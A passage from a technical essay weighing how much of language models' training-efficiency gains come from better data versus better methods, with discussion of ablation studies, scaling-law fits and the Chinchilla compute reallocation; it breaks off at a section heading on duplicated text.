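Ho's best guess was that training efficiency improves about tenfold per year, a personal judgment informed by studies whose central estimates run from 3 to about 20 times per year. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. The two models differ in architecture, but Ho could not see how those differences would explain a factor of a million, so he looked for another explanation.

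He offers two explanations, that some methods bring larger gains at larger scale and that data has improved. Among the improvements in data, he gives most weight to synthetic text and distillation, where the compute used by the model that produces the data is usually not counted. He also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need greater scale.

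This reasoning depends on the tenfold guess. At 2 times per year, the low end of Ho's 80 percent interval, six years of progress come to a factor of only 64, and changes in method might explain most of that. Uncertainty about the total therefore weakens the argument that data must explain what methods alone cannot.

Ho himself has doubts about this view. Some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, so these cannot be the whole explanation. He does not rely on his earlier finding that most gains came through "data efficiency", because he considers it weak evidence. He also suspects that distillation matters less for frontier models, although he thinks OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

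### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b avoids one weakness of the Qwen3 example, because the two models used about the same training compute. His estimate of 2 to 5 times per year compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over the five years between their releases.

Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 at equal compute measures the combined effect of a new architecture, a very different split between parameters and tokens, and five years of improvement in the training text. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters on each token. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, gpt-oss-20b could be trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 50 times as many.

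It also includes post-training and help from other models. According to *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples and then applied reinforcement learning with a large amount of compute, as it had for the reasoning model o4-mini. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI also used large-scale distillation. GPT-3 had neither a reasoning stage nor a stronger model to learn from. The comparison is good evidence that a given amount of pretraining compute now produces a much better model, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from better pretraining text.

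### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorts the changes more finely in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He stresses that he has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly. His five categories are:

1. Improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes thinks these have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
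2. Techniques that make it practical for models to read very long texts. He considers them important but has no figure for them.
3. Optimizations for particular hardware. These save time and money but cannot continue indefinitely, since a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy.
4. Better data, including expert-written examples, synthetic text, distillation and filtering.
5. Changes that add new abilities, such as reasoning and the use of images, which he does not think efficiency can measure.

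Byrnes agrees with Millidge that better data has improved the best models, at least on benchmarks and in practical use, but he does not know how much it has reduced training compute. His only estimate of the effect of data comes from nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from better data. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat is trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected set of educational web text.

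Only the factors for learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Their product is 40, and data accounts for 56 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes proposed the eightfold gain from data as one of a set of plausible factors whose product is 600, and did not measure it. A larger factor for methods would leave a smaller one for data.

Commenters challenged both the numbers and the categories. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that Muon alone gave about a twofold gain. In the revised version, Byrnes raised his estimate for the first category from 3–5x to as much as 10x. Another commenter would count synthetic text as a gain in methods, because better algorithms produce it.

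A third person had assumed that published efficiency gains obviously include better data. Byrnes replied that Ho and colleagues based their estimate on perplexity, which he expects better training text to improve only slightly. If he is right, data could explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. Ho's two positions would then be about different measures of progress.

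### Why released models rarely settle the matter

The sharpest disagreement in the comments on Byrnes's essay was about DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, and two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. A commenter compared their scores on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Gopher reached the same scores with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it split that compute between parameters and tokens in the older, less efficient way. None of the three used distillation, text aimed at benchmarks or paid data contractors. The commenter saw this as a tenfold gain without the kinds of data that Millidge emphasizes, but could not point to any published method that caused it.

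Byrnes replied that Gopher's ordinary text may have been better. Its corpus, MassiveText, contained 2.7 terabytes of news and 2.1 terabytes of text from 4 million books, about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, the public corpus used to train the other two families. He added that DeepMind might equally have had better unpublished methods or more careful tuning. Since Gopher was the oldest of the three, he thought the comparison slightly favored the data explanation, if it favored either.

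The 20-fold difference overstates how much more book text was used to train Gopher. Books made up 27 percent of its training text, while the Pile's 101 gibibytes of books are about an eighth of that corpus. For the same number of training tokens, Gopher's training would have included only about twice as much book text as training on the Pile, although from a wider range of books. It is unclear whether this could produce a tenfold gain.

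More benchmark scores for these three families would not resolve the dispute, because Gopher and Pythia differ in both methods and text. DeepMind trained Gopher with its own methods on its own dataset, MassiveText, while another group trained Pythia with its own methods on the Pile. Separating the two causes would require training a model with Pythia's methods on MassiveText, or with Gopher's methods on the Pile. Outsiders cannot run the first test because DeepMind has not released MassiveText. The same problem affects Qwen3 and Llama 2, and most other pairs of released models, because developers tend to change their text and methods together.

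Millidge proposed an experiment to fill this gap. A researcher would take an architecture and training recipe from 2022 and another from 2025, and train each on a corpus from 2022, such as the Pile, and on one from 2025, such as Qwen3's, using the same compute in every run. Millidge would bet heavily that the corpora make the larger difference, but he allows that he could be wrong. In September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tried the idea on a small scale, with public recipes and corpora.

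## The view that a few changes in architecture and scaling explain most of it

Millidge's experiment would vary both the text and the methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT varied only the methods and explained the savings differently. Their 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain since 2012 to two changes. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, which process all the tokens of a passage at once. The other is the Chinchilla reallocation. Both save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs.

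The November 2025 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while the latest revision traces a 3,360-fold gain. The paper's listing for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives the older figure.

### Small gains from most new methods

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4, a filtered web corpus, and split the text with GPT-2's tokenizer. Any difference between two models therefore comes from the methods. They began with ablations, which replace one component with an older one to see how much performance drops. The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 72 million tokens. For each variant, they tried several learning rates and then measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. A loss of 5.3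 is a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

| Change | What it affects | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Post-RMSNorm to pre-RMSNorm | Where the network rescales its signals | 1.87 |
| SGD to AdamW | Optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Pre-layernorm to pre-RMSNorm | How the network rescales its signals | 1.09 |
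| Older to newer schedules | How the learning rate changes during training | under 1.05 |

The gains measured by reversing each change separately do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once to build a "Retro" Transformer, similar to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Reversing components one at a time therefore exaggerates each one's importance.

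The figure of 1.33 comes from trend lines fitted to many runs. Individual training curves give 2.7, which is twice as large but still below the prediction. Switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold.

### A second measurement on a fixed corpus

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran similar tests with larger models. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, on OpenWebText for 50,000 steps per run. They recorded how many steps a variant needed to match the final loss of a plain baseline. Because every step at a given model size took about the same compute, the ratio of the baseline's steps to the variant's gives the compute-equivalent gain.

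| Change to the baseline | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention barely reduces the number of operations, but it cut training time by about a fifth in the smaller model and a third in the larger by making better use of the chip's memory. Multi-query attention and sparse attention reduce the memory or computation that attention needs, which helps mainly when running a finished model or handling long texts. They did not make training more efficient at these sizes.

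Here the three separate gains nearly multiply. Their product is 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger, slightly above the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. The Retro Transformer results may differ because Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a finished design whose parts suited one another, whereas Sanderson and colleagues added components to a plain model. The two teams also tested different sets of components.

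Sanderson and colleagues describe layer normalization and rotary encoding as useful at every scale, but the combined gain halved when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs were also short compared with full training of the larger model, which the researchers estimate would take about 600,000 steps. A change that speeds up early training may matter less by the end.

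The results for the last two methods warrant more caution. In the larger model, both finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1, but the published values are below 1.

Even so, both studies find that the newer components brought less than tenfold gains in small models, far below the 22,000-fold figure. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similarly small gain, 3.7-fold, from six years of changes in training recipes.

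### Why growing compute can look like a stream of inventions

To find out whether the gains increase with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. In the November 2025 version, the Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. They tuned the learning rate with equal effort for each design and fitted a curve of this form to the best results at each level of compute:

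L − E = k/C^a

The left side is the part of the loss that training can still remove, k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times more compute removes about 19 percent of this loss in a Transformer but only 14 percent in an LSTM.

That difference compounds. Suppose a Transformer trained with compute C_T and an LSTM trained with compute C_L reach the same loss. Setting the two curves equal gives

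C_L ∝ C_T^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C_T^1.39

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM, C_L/C_T, grows as C_T^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues call such a gain scale-dependent. But the modern and Retro Transformers had nearly the same exponent. The changes since 2017 shifted the curve slightly but did not make it steeper, so their gain stays roughly constant as compute grows.

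In an example from Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, everyone adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size of the training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows an extra tenfold gain in efficiency. That is nearly 40 percent a year, although nobody invented anything in those seven years.

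The rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. In the November 2025 version, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency gain grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of two relative to dense Transformers.

How much this effect distorts the estimate by Ho and colleagues is less certain. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues' sample includes models of many sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistical method should in principle show no progress. But training compute and publication date rise together so closely in the sample that it is hard to separate their effects with this method.

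Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the two effects using the totals from the first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400-fold at the growing compute of the largest models, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

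### From small runs to a 3,360-fold gain

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023. They then multiplied three components.

| Component, at the 2023 frontier | November 2025 | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule of Kaplan and colleagues | 725 | 352 |
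| Chinchilla reallocation | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Scale-dependent share of the total, on a logarithmic scale | 89% | 88% |
| Remaining factor to reach 22,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The 2.6 for scale-invariant changes is roughly the measured 1.33 multiplied by 2, the figure for mixture-of-experts that Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. The 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is a little more than a doubling each year.

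The switch to Transformers accounts for most of the total, but its estimated gain is also the least certain. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 9.6-fold gain, using a formula that applied the same multiplier at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues calculated a gain of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP from published translation results. A gain that varies with scale could reconcile these figures with the 352-fold estimate, but only if the LSTM's scaling trend continues far beyond the measured runs.

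Nobody has checked that the trend continues at frontier scale. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 frontier. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes the method as "heroically extrapolating" and notes that the scale-dependence might change at larger scales. He understands from Gundlach that the project was short of compute.

Over such a wide range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated advantage. With exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the Transformer's advantage grows about 87-fold over five orders of magnitude. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070, the growth would be 44-fold, and if it were 0.064, it would be about 180-fold. The estimate of this component halved between the two versions, which shows how easily it can change.

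Differences in tuning could have distorted the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, and the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found for them agree with those from another careful study. They found very little work on scaling LSTMs to compare with, and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap. They cite SGD as a precedent, because researchers long considered it unsuitable for Transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with AdamW by using very small batches and high momentum.

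Earlier research on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found no difference between LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 study of translation that found little difference even when the models mixed LSTM and Transformer parts. But a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers. Some scale-dependence seems well supported, especially since the Transformer's measured advantage in the November 2025 version grew from 6.3-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4, but the number 352 has much weaker support.

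A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post introducing the paper, argued that a twofold gain is too low an estimate for mixture-of-experts. These networks need more tokens for each parameter they use, so a comparison that gives both designs the same amount of text understates their advantage. The commenter estimated that if each design gets its own best amount, the gain is threefold for networks that use one eighth of their parameters at a time and sixfold for those that use one thirty-second. Forethought cites two studies with larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, both increasing with compute. In their latest revision, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling mixture-of-experts may be scale-dependent, but they leave these out, along with Muon and recent techniques for long texts, because they fall outside the period studied.

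### What a fixed corpus can show about data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. They estimate from published corpus comparisons that most common web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. They leave this factor out of the 3,360 and name data selection as one possible source of the remaining 6.5-fold gap, along with better tokenizers and many small innovations that they did not test.

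The 6.5-fold gap is too uncertain to serve as an upper limit on data's contribution, because it is one very uncertain number divided by another. On a logarithmic scale, it is 19 percent of the 22,000-fold gain. It doubled from 3.2 to 6.5 when Gundlach and colleagues revised their LSTM results, although they had learned nothing new about data. If mixture-of-experts gave a 7-fold gain instead of 2-fold, the gap would shrink to 1.9. The 22,000 figure is no more certain, and the slower halving times that Ho and colleagues also report would shrink the gap or remove it.

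The experiments could not have detected progress from better data because every model was trained on C4. Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition also held the data fixed. Doing so makes the C4 experiments a good measurement of methods, but they cannot show that methods matter more than data.

The study by Sanderson and colleagues has the same limitation. Their co-author Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writes "We treated data as fixed" and adds that they measured pretraining loss, not what the models could do. Still, a fixed corpus is an advantage over comparisons of published models. In the part of their paper that uses published results, their upper estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts is the 11-fold difference in training hours between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They acknowledge that their calculations cannot account for differences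 in training data, so some of that gain could come from better text.

Repeating the experiment with a second corpus would not solve the problem, because Gundlach and colleagues score their models by loss on text from C4, which favors models trained on similar text. A model trained on textbooks might answer more questions correctly but predict ordinary web pages less well. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author varied the corpus for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, so they scored their models on ten benchmarks instead.

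A better corpus also may not give the same gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the training data largely determines the scaling exponent, and a 2022 study in which well-chosen data made the error fall faster than any power law. If better text steepens the curve, a threefold gain in small runs could be much larger at the frontier. But Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew and eventually disappeared.

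Data's share of the progress also depends on the starting point. The switch to Transformers outweighs everything else if the baseline is an LSTM from 2012. If the baseline is instead a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule, the factor of 352 drops out, and the two remaining components come to about 10-fold by 2023. A threefold gain from better text would then be about a third of the combined progress on a logarithmic scale, and a tenfold gain would be half. Millidge was writing mainly about the years after 2022, when nearly every language model was already a Transformer, so he could be right about those years even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the decade before.

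## Does the Chinchilla reallocation count as an algorithmic gain?

When the baseline is a Transformer scaled by the 2020 rule, the Chinchilla reallocation accounts for a factor of 3.7 in the roughly tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues trace up to 2023, or 58 percent on a logarithmic scale. They count all of it as algorithmic. Counting it as data progress instead would attribute most of the gain since the first large Transformers to data. The reallocation is hard to classify because it saves compute by using fewer parameters and more text, which makes it partly a change in algorithm and partly a change in data.

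### The two recommendations

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a growing compute budget should go mainly into larger models. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They advised training very large models on a fairly modest amount of data and stopping well before the loss levels off.

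In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. By that standard, the largest models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
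| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind tested the reallocation by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0. DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the mixture of text slightly, so the reallocation may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller, cleaner experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the new rule recommended, ended with a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, close to the size the 2020 rule recommended.

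### Deriving the best split

The recommendation follows from the scaling law. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, choosing N also determines D, which is C/(6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger model reduces the second term but increases the third, because it leaves less compute for tokens. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

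At this point, one percent more parameters would help exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. That constant depends on the ratio of B to A. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* gives an example in which both exponents are about 0.35 and a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

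### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one schedule for all their runs. This made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting it one step at a time, in more than 900 training runs on two corpora. The table shows the exponent relating the best model size to compute after each step.

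| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Leaving out the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, understates compute by roughly 10 percent in the larger models and 90 percent in the smallest. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models needed extra text to complete it. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference.

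In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song give more weight to how the 2020 study counted parameters. They generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, leaving out the vocabulary parameters and using only the small model sizes of the 2020 study. The resulting exponent was close to the original 0.73, at 0.74 or 0.78 depending on the formula's constants. They also trained five very small models, and the exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.74 when they stopped counting the vocabulary parameters.

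The two explanations overlap because both involve parts of the network that handle the vocabulary, and neither involves better text. Porian and colleagues got almost the same results from both corpora, which is good evidence that the 2020 rule resulted from mistakes in measurement and tuning.

The Chinchilla analysis contained a mistake too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a chart in the original paper and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published constants worse. At Chinchilla's scale, the original fit implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants give about 20, in line with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues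 used. The refit therefore supports their recommendation but changes the estimated savings.

### GPT-3's loss for a third of the compute

GPT-3 shows how large the saving could be. The following is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. With the original Chinchilla constants, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a loss of

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of tokens. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens gives

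1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00

Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the smaller model would take 1.08 × 10²³, about a third as much, but would require four times as much text.

With the refitted constants, the predicted loss is 2.01 for GPT-3 and slightly worse, 2.04, for the 15-billion-parameter model. The model that matches GPT-3 with the least compute now has 41 billion parameters and trains on 780 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain falls from 2.9 to 1.6. It needs 2.6 times as much text as GPT-3, down from 4 times. Both sets of constants apply to text like DeepMind's, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different corpus.

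### Two published estimates

Ho and colleagues treat the new scaling law as an algorithmic innovation that reduces the compute requirement two- to fourfold for frontier models. In their appendix, they put the gain at 1.75-fold for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each compute budget, they took the lowest loss predicted by the 2020 formula and used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute would reach the same loss. This treats the two formulas' losses as comparable, although the formulas were fitted to different corpora with different tokenizers, so the result may include differences unrelated to how compute is split between model size and training data.

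Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem by using the Chinchilla formula for both sides of the comparison. They calculate the loss it predicts for a model sized by the 2020 rule, then find the least compute that would give the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain is 3.7-fold with the original constants and about 2.4-fold with the refitted ones.

The gain grows with scale because the 2020 rule adds text too slowly. As the compute budget C rises, the shortage of tokens becomes the main source of avoidable loss. Under the rule, that part of the loss shrinks only as C^−0.076, while with the best split the avoidable loss shrinks as C^−0.15. At very large budgets, the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' formula grows approximately as C^0.51, so it slightly more than triples with each tenfold increase in compute.

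The estimates of 3.7-fold and fourfold are therefore further apart than they look, because they apply to different amounts of compute. The 3.7-fold estimate is for a budget taken from a trend line through notable models, about a twenty-fourth of GPT-3's compute. At PaLM's scale, Ho and colleagues estimate a fourfold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about 26-fold.

Developers probably never lost that much, because they did not follow the 2020 rule so strictly. Under the version of the rule that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have had about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, and the gain over such a model is 11-fold by their formula. OpenAI chose a much smaller model and three times as much text, and the gain over the real GPT-3 is between 1.6- and 2.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know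 which rule many developers followed. A gain of around two- to threefold at GPT-3's scale seems a more realistic estimate of what developers actually saved than 11-fold.

### The case for each label

The strongest reason to call the reallocation a method is that DeepMind already had the text. It trained both Gopher and Chinchilla on MassiveText, and every run behind the new scaling law used less than one full pass through its data. Gopher's developers could have used four times as many tokens without collecting a new corpus. They didn't know that this would help, and the better split required no extra compute. The reallocation also counts as a method under Gundlach and colleagues' definition of a training algorithm, which includes everything except compute.

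But knowing the better split helps only a developer who has enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, far more than anyone used at the time, and called for more work on collecting data. They also expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good. If a developer has to find or clean new text before using the better split, some of the saving depends on that work.

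Suppose a developer wants to match GPT-3's predicted loss but has a limited supply of fresh text. The next table extends the earlier calculation.

| Fresh text available | Parameters needed, original constants | Gain | Parameters needed, refitted constants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 175 billion | none | 175 billion | none |
| 600 billion tokens | 35 billion | 2.5 | 55 billion | 1.6 |
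| 1.2 trillion tokens | 15 billion | 2.9 | 28 billion | 1.6 |

The gain requires both the Chinchilla result and more text. A developer with only 300 billion tokens saves no compute by knowing the result, and one with 1.2 trillion tokens who still follows the 2020 rule saves none either, because most of the text goes unused. A Shapley calculation would therefore credit the result and the extra text with half the gain each. The table also shows that a modest amount of extra text is enough for most of the saving, so text was a weaker constraint in 2022 than the fourfold figure suggests.

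The supply of fresh text is a stronger constraint now. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extend the scaling law to developers who have run out of fresh text and must spend further compute on repeated or paraphrased text, which is usually worth less. They distinguish cases where the model is limited mainly by compute, by data or by its own size. According to their fit, the usual compute-optimal split is the wrong choice across most of the range that matters in practice. They trained models of only up to 600 million parameters, so applying this result to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. Still, once text is scarce, the best split depends on the size of the corpus as well as the compute budget, so it is no longer purely a matter of method.

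### Training past the optimum

Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that hardware limits led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was efficient.

Qwen3-32B, for example, has more than 1,100 training tokens per parameter. According to the refitted formula, a model with 125 billion parameters could reach the same loss on 2.2 trillion tokens with about a quarter of the training compute. But it would need almost four times as much compute for each input or output token when used. At 2N operations per token, Qwen3-32B would make up for its extra training compute after about 28 trillion tokens of use, a plausible amount for a popular model.

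These numbers are rough because they come from applying constants fitted to DeepMind's text far outside the range of the original runs. With the original constants, the extra training compute is only 1.5 times the minimum instead of 4 times. However, Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which scaling predictions remained reliable for models trained well past the optimum.

Neither "method" nor "data" works well as a label for such a model. If the split between parameters and tokens counts as method, Qwen3-32B looks like a step backwards, although its developers probably understood the trade-off better than GPT-3's did. If the split counts as data, the model's 36 trillion tokens look like progress, although the extra tokens raised the training compute needed to reach its loss. The real gain is that the model takes less compute to run than a larger model with the same loss, which a measure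 of training efficiency leaves out.

A better approach is to account separately for how compute is split between model size and training data. An analyst would first estimate how much more compute each model used than the minimum needed to reach the same loss on the same kind of text, and then compare text and methods after removing that excess. For the change from Gopher to Chinchilla, the excess disappeared because DeepMind learned that a different split was better, so "method" is the better label if one is needed. That label would be misleading for a developer who could adopt the better split only after assembling a larger corpus.

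### Whether better text changes the best ratio

This separation is clean only if the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for good and bad text. A 2024 finding by Bi and colleagues, cited in *Chinchilla Scaling*, suggests that better text lowers this ratio. Under the scaling law, this may be because a developer needs fewer tokens when each one teaches the model more, and can use the compute saved for more parameters.

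Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add quality to the formula. Their data term is B/(D^β Q^γ), where Q is 1 for clean text and lower for corrupted text. They trained language models on samples of C4 in which they had replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones, and estimated both γ and β at about 0.4. If α is also about 0.4, the derivation above makes the best ratio proportional to 1/Q, so corrupting half the documents would double it. But they used only one model size in these experiments, so they could not observe the best ratio directly. Random tokens are also a poor imitation of the difference between an ordinary web page and a good textbook.

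A more direct measurement, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), found no such effect. The best ratio was around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for several ways of selecting text from two large web collections, within the margin of error, and showed no clear trend with compute. Porian and colleagues found similar ratios on their two corpora after all the corrections, between 11 and 22 on one and between 14 and 16 on the other.

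The difference between 10 and 20 tokens per parameter may have nothing to do with data quality. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) shows that the best ratio of data to parameters is nearly constant when data is measured in bytes, but not when it is measured in tokens. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token therefore lowers the best number of tokens per parameter for the same text. Ratios from studies with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

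The 2025 measurements deserve more weight than the argument from the formula, because they varied the selection of real text and looked for the best model size. They also suggest that better text does more than act like extra tokens of the old text, which would reduce only the data term and lower the best ratio. If the ratio stays the same, better text probably reduces the parameter term in about the same proportion, perhaps because cleaner text is easier for a small model to learn. In that case, an analyst can correct for the split first and then measure the value of better text. If Bi and colleagues' result holds more widely, part of the benefit of better text comes from the larger model it allows, and an experiment that changes the corpus but keeps the old split will underestimate that benefit.

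## How much repeated and duplicated text is worth

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the model sees each token only once, but real training often repeats text. A web corpus may contain thousands of copies of the same page, so it holds less distinct text than its size suggests. Developers with a small corpus may also train on it several times, which teaches the model more than a single pass but less than the same number of fresh tokens would. Researchers who ignore either problem when estimating efficiency can mistake a difference in the amount of distinct text for a difference in methods or data quality.

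### Finding the copies

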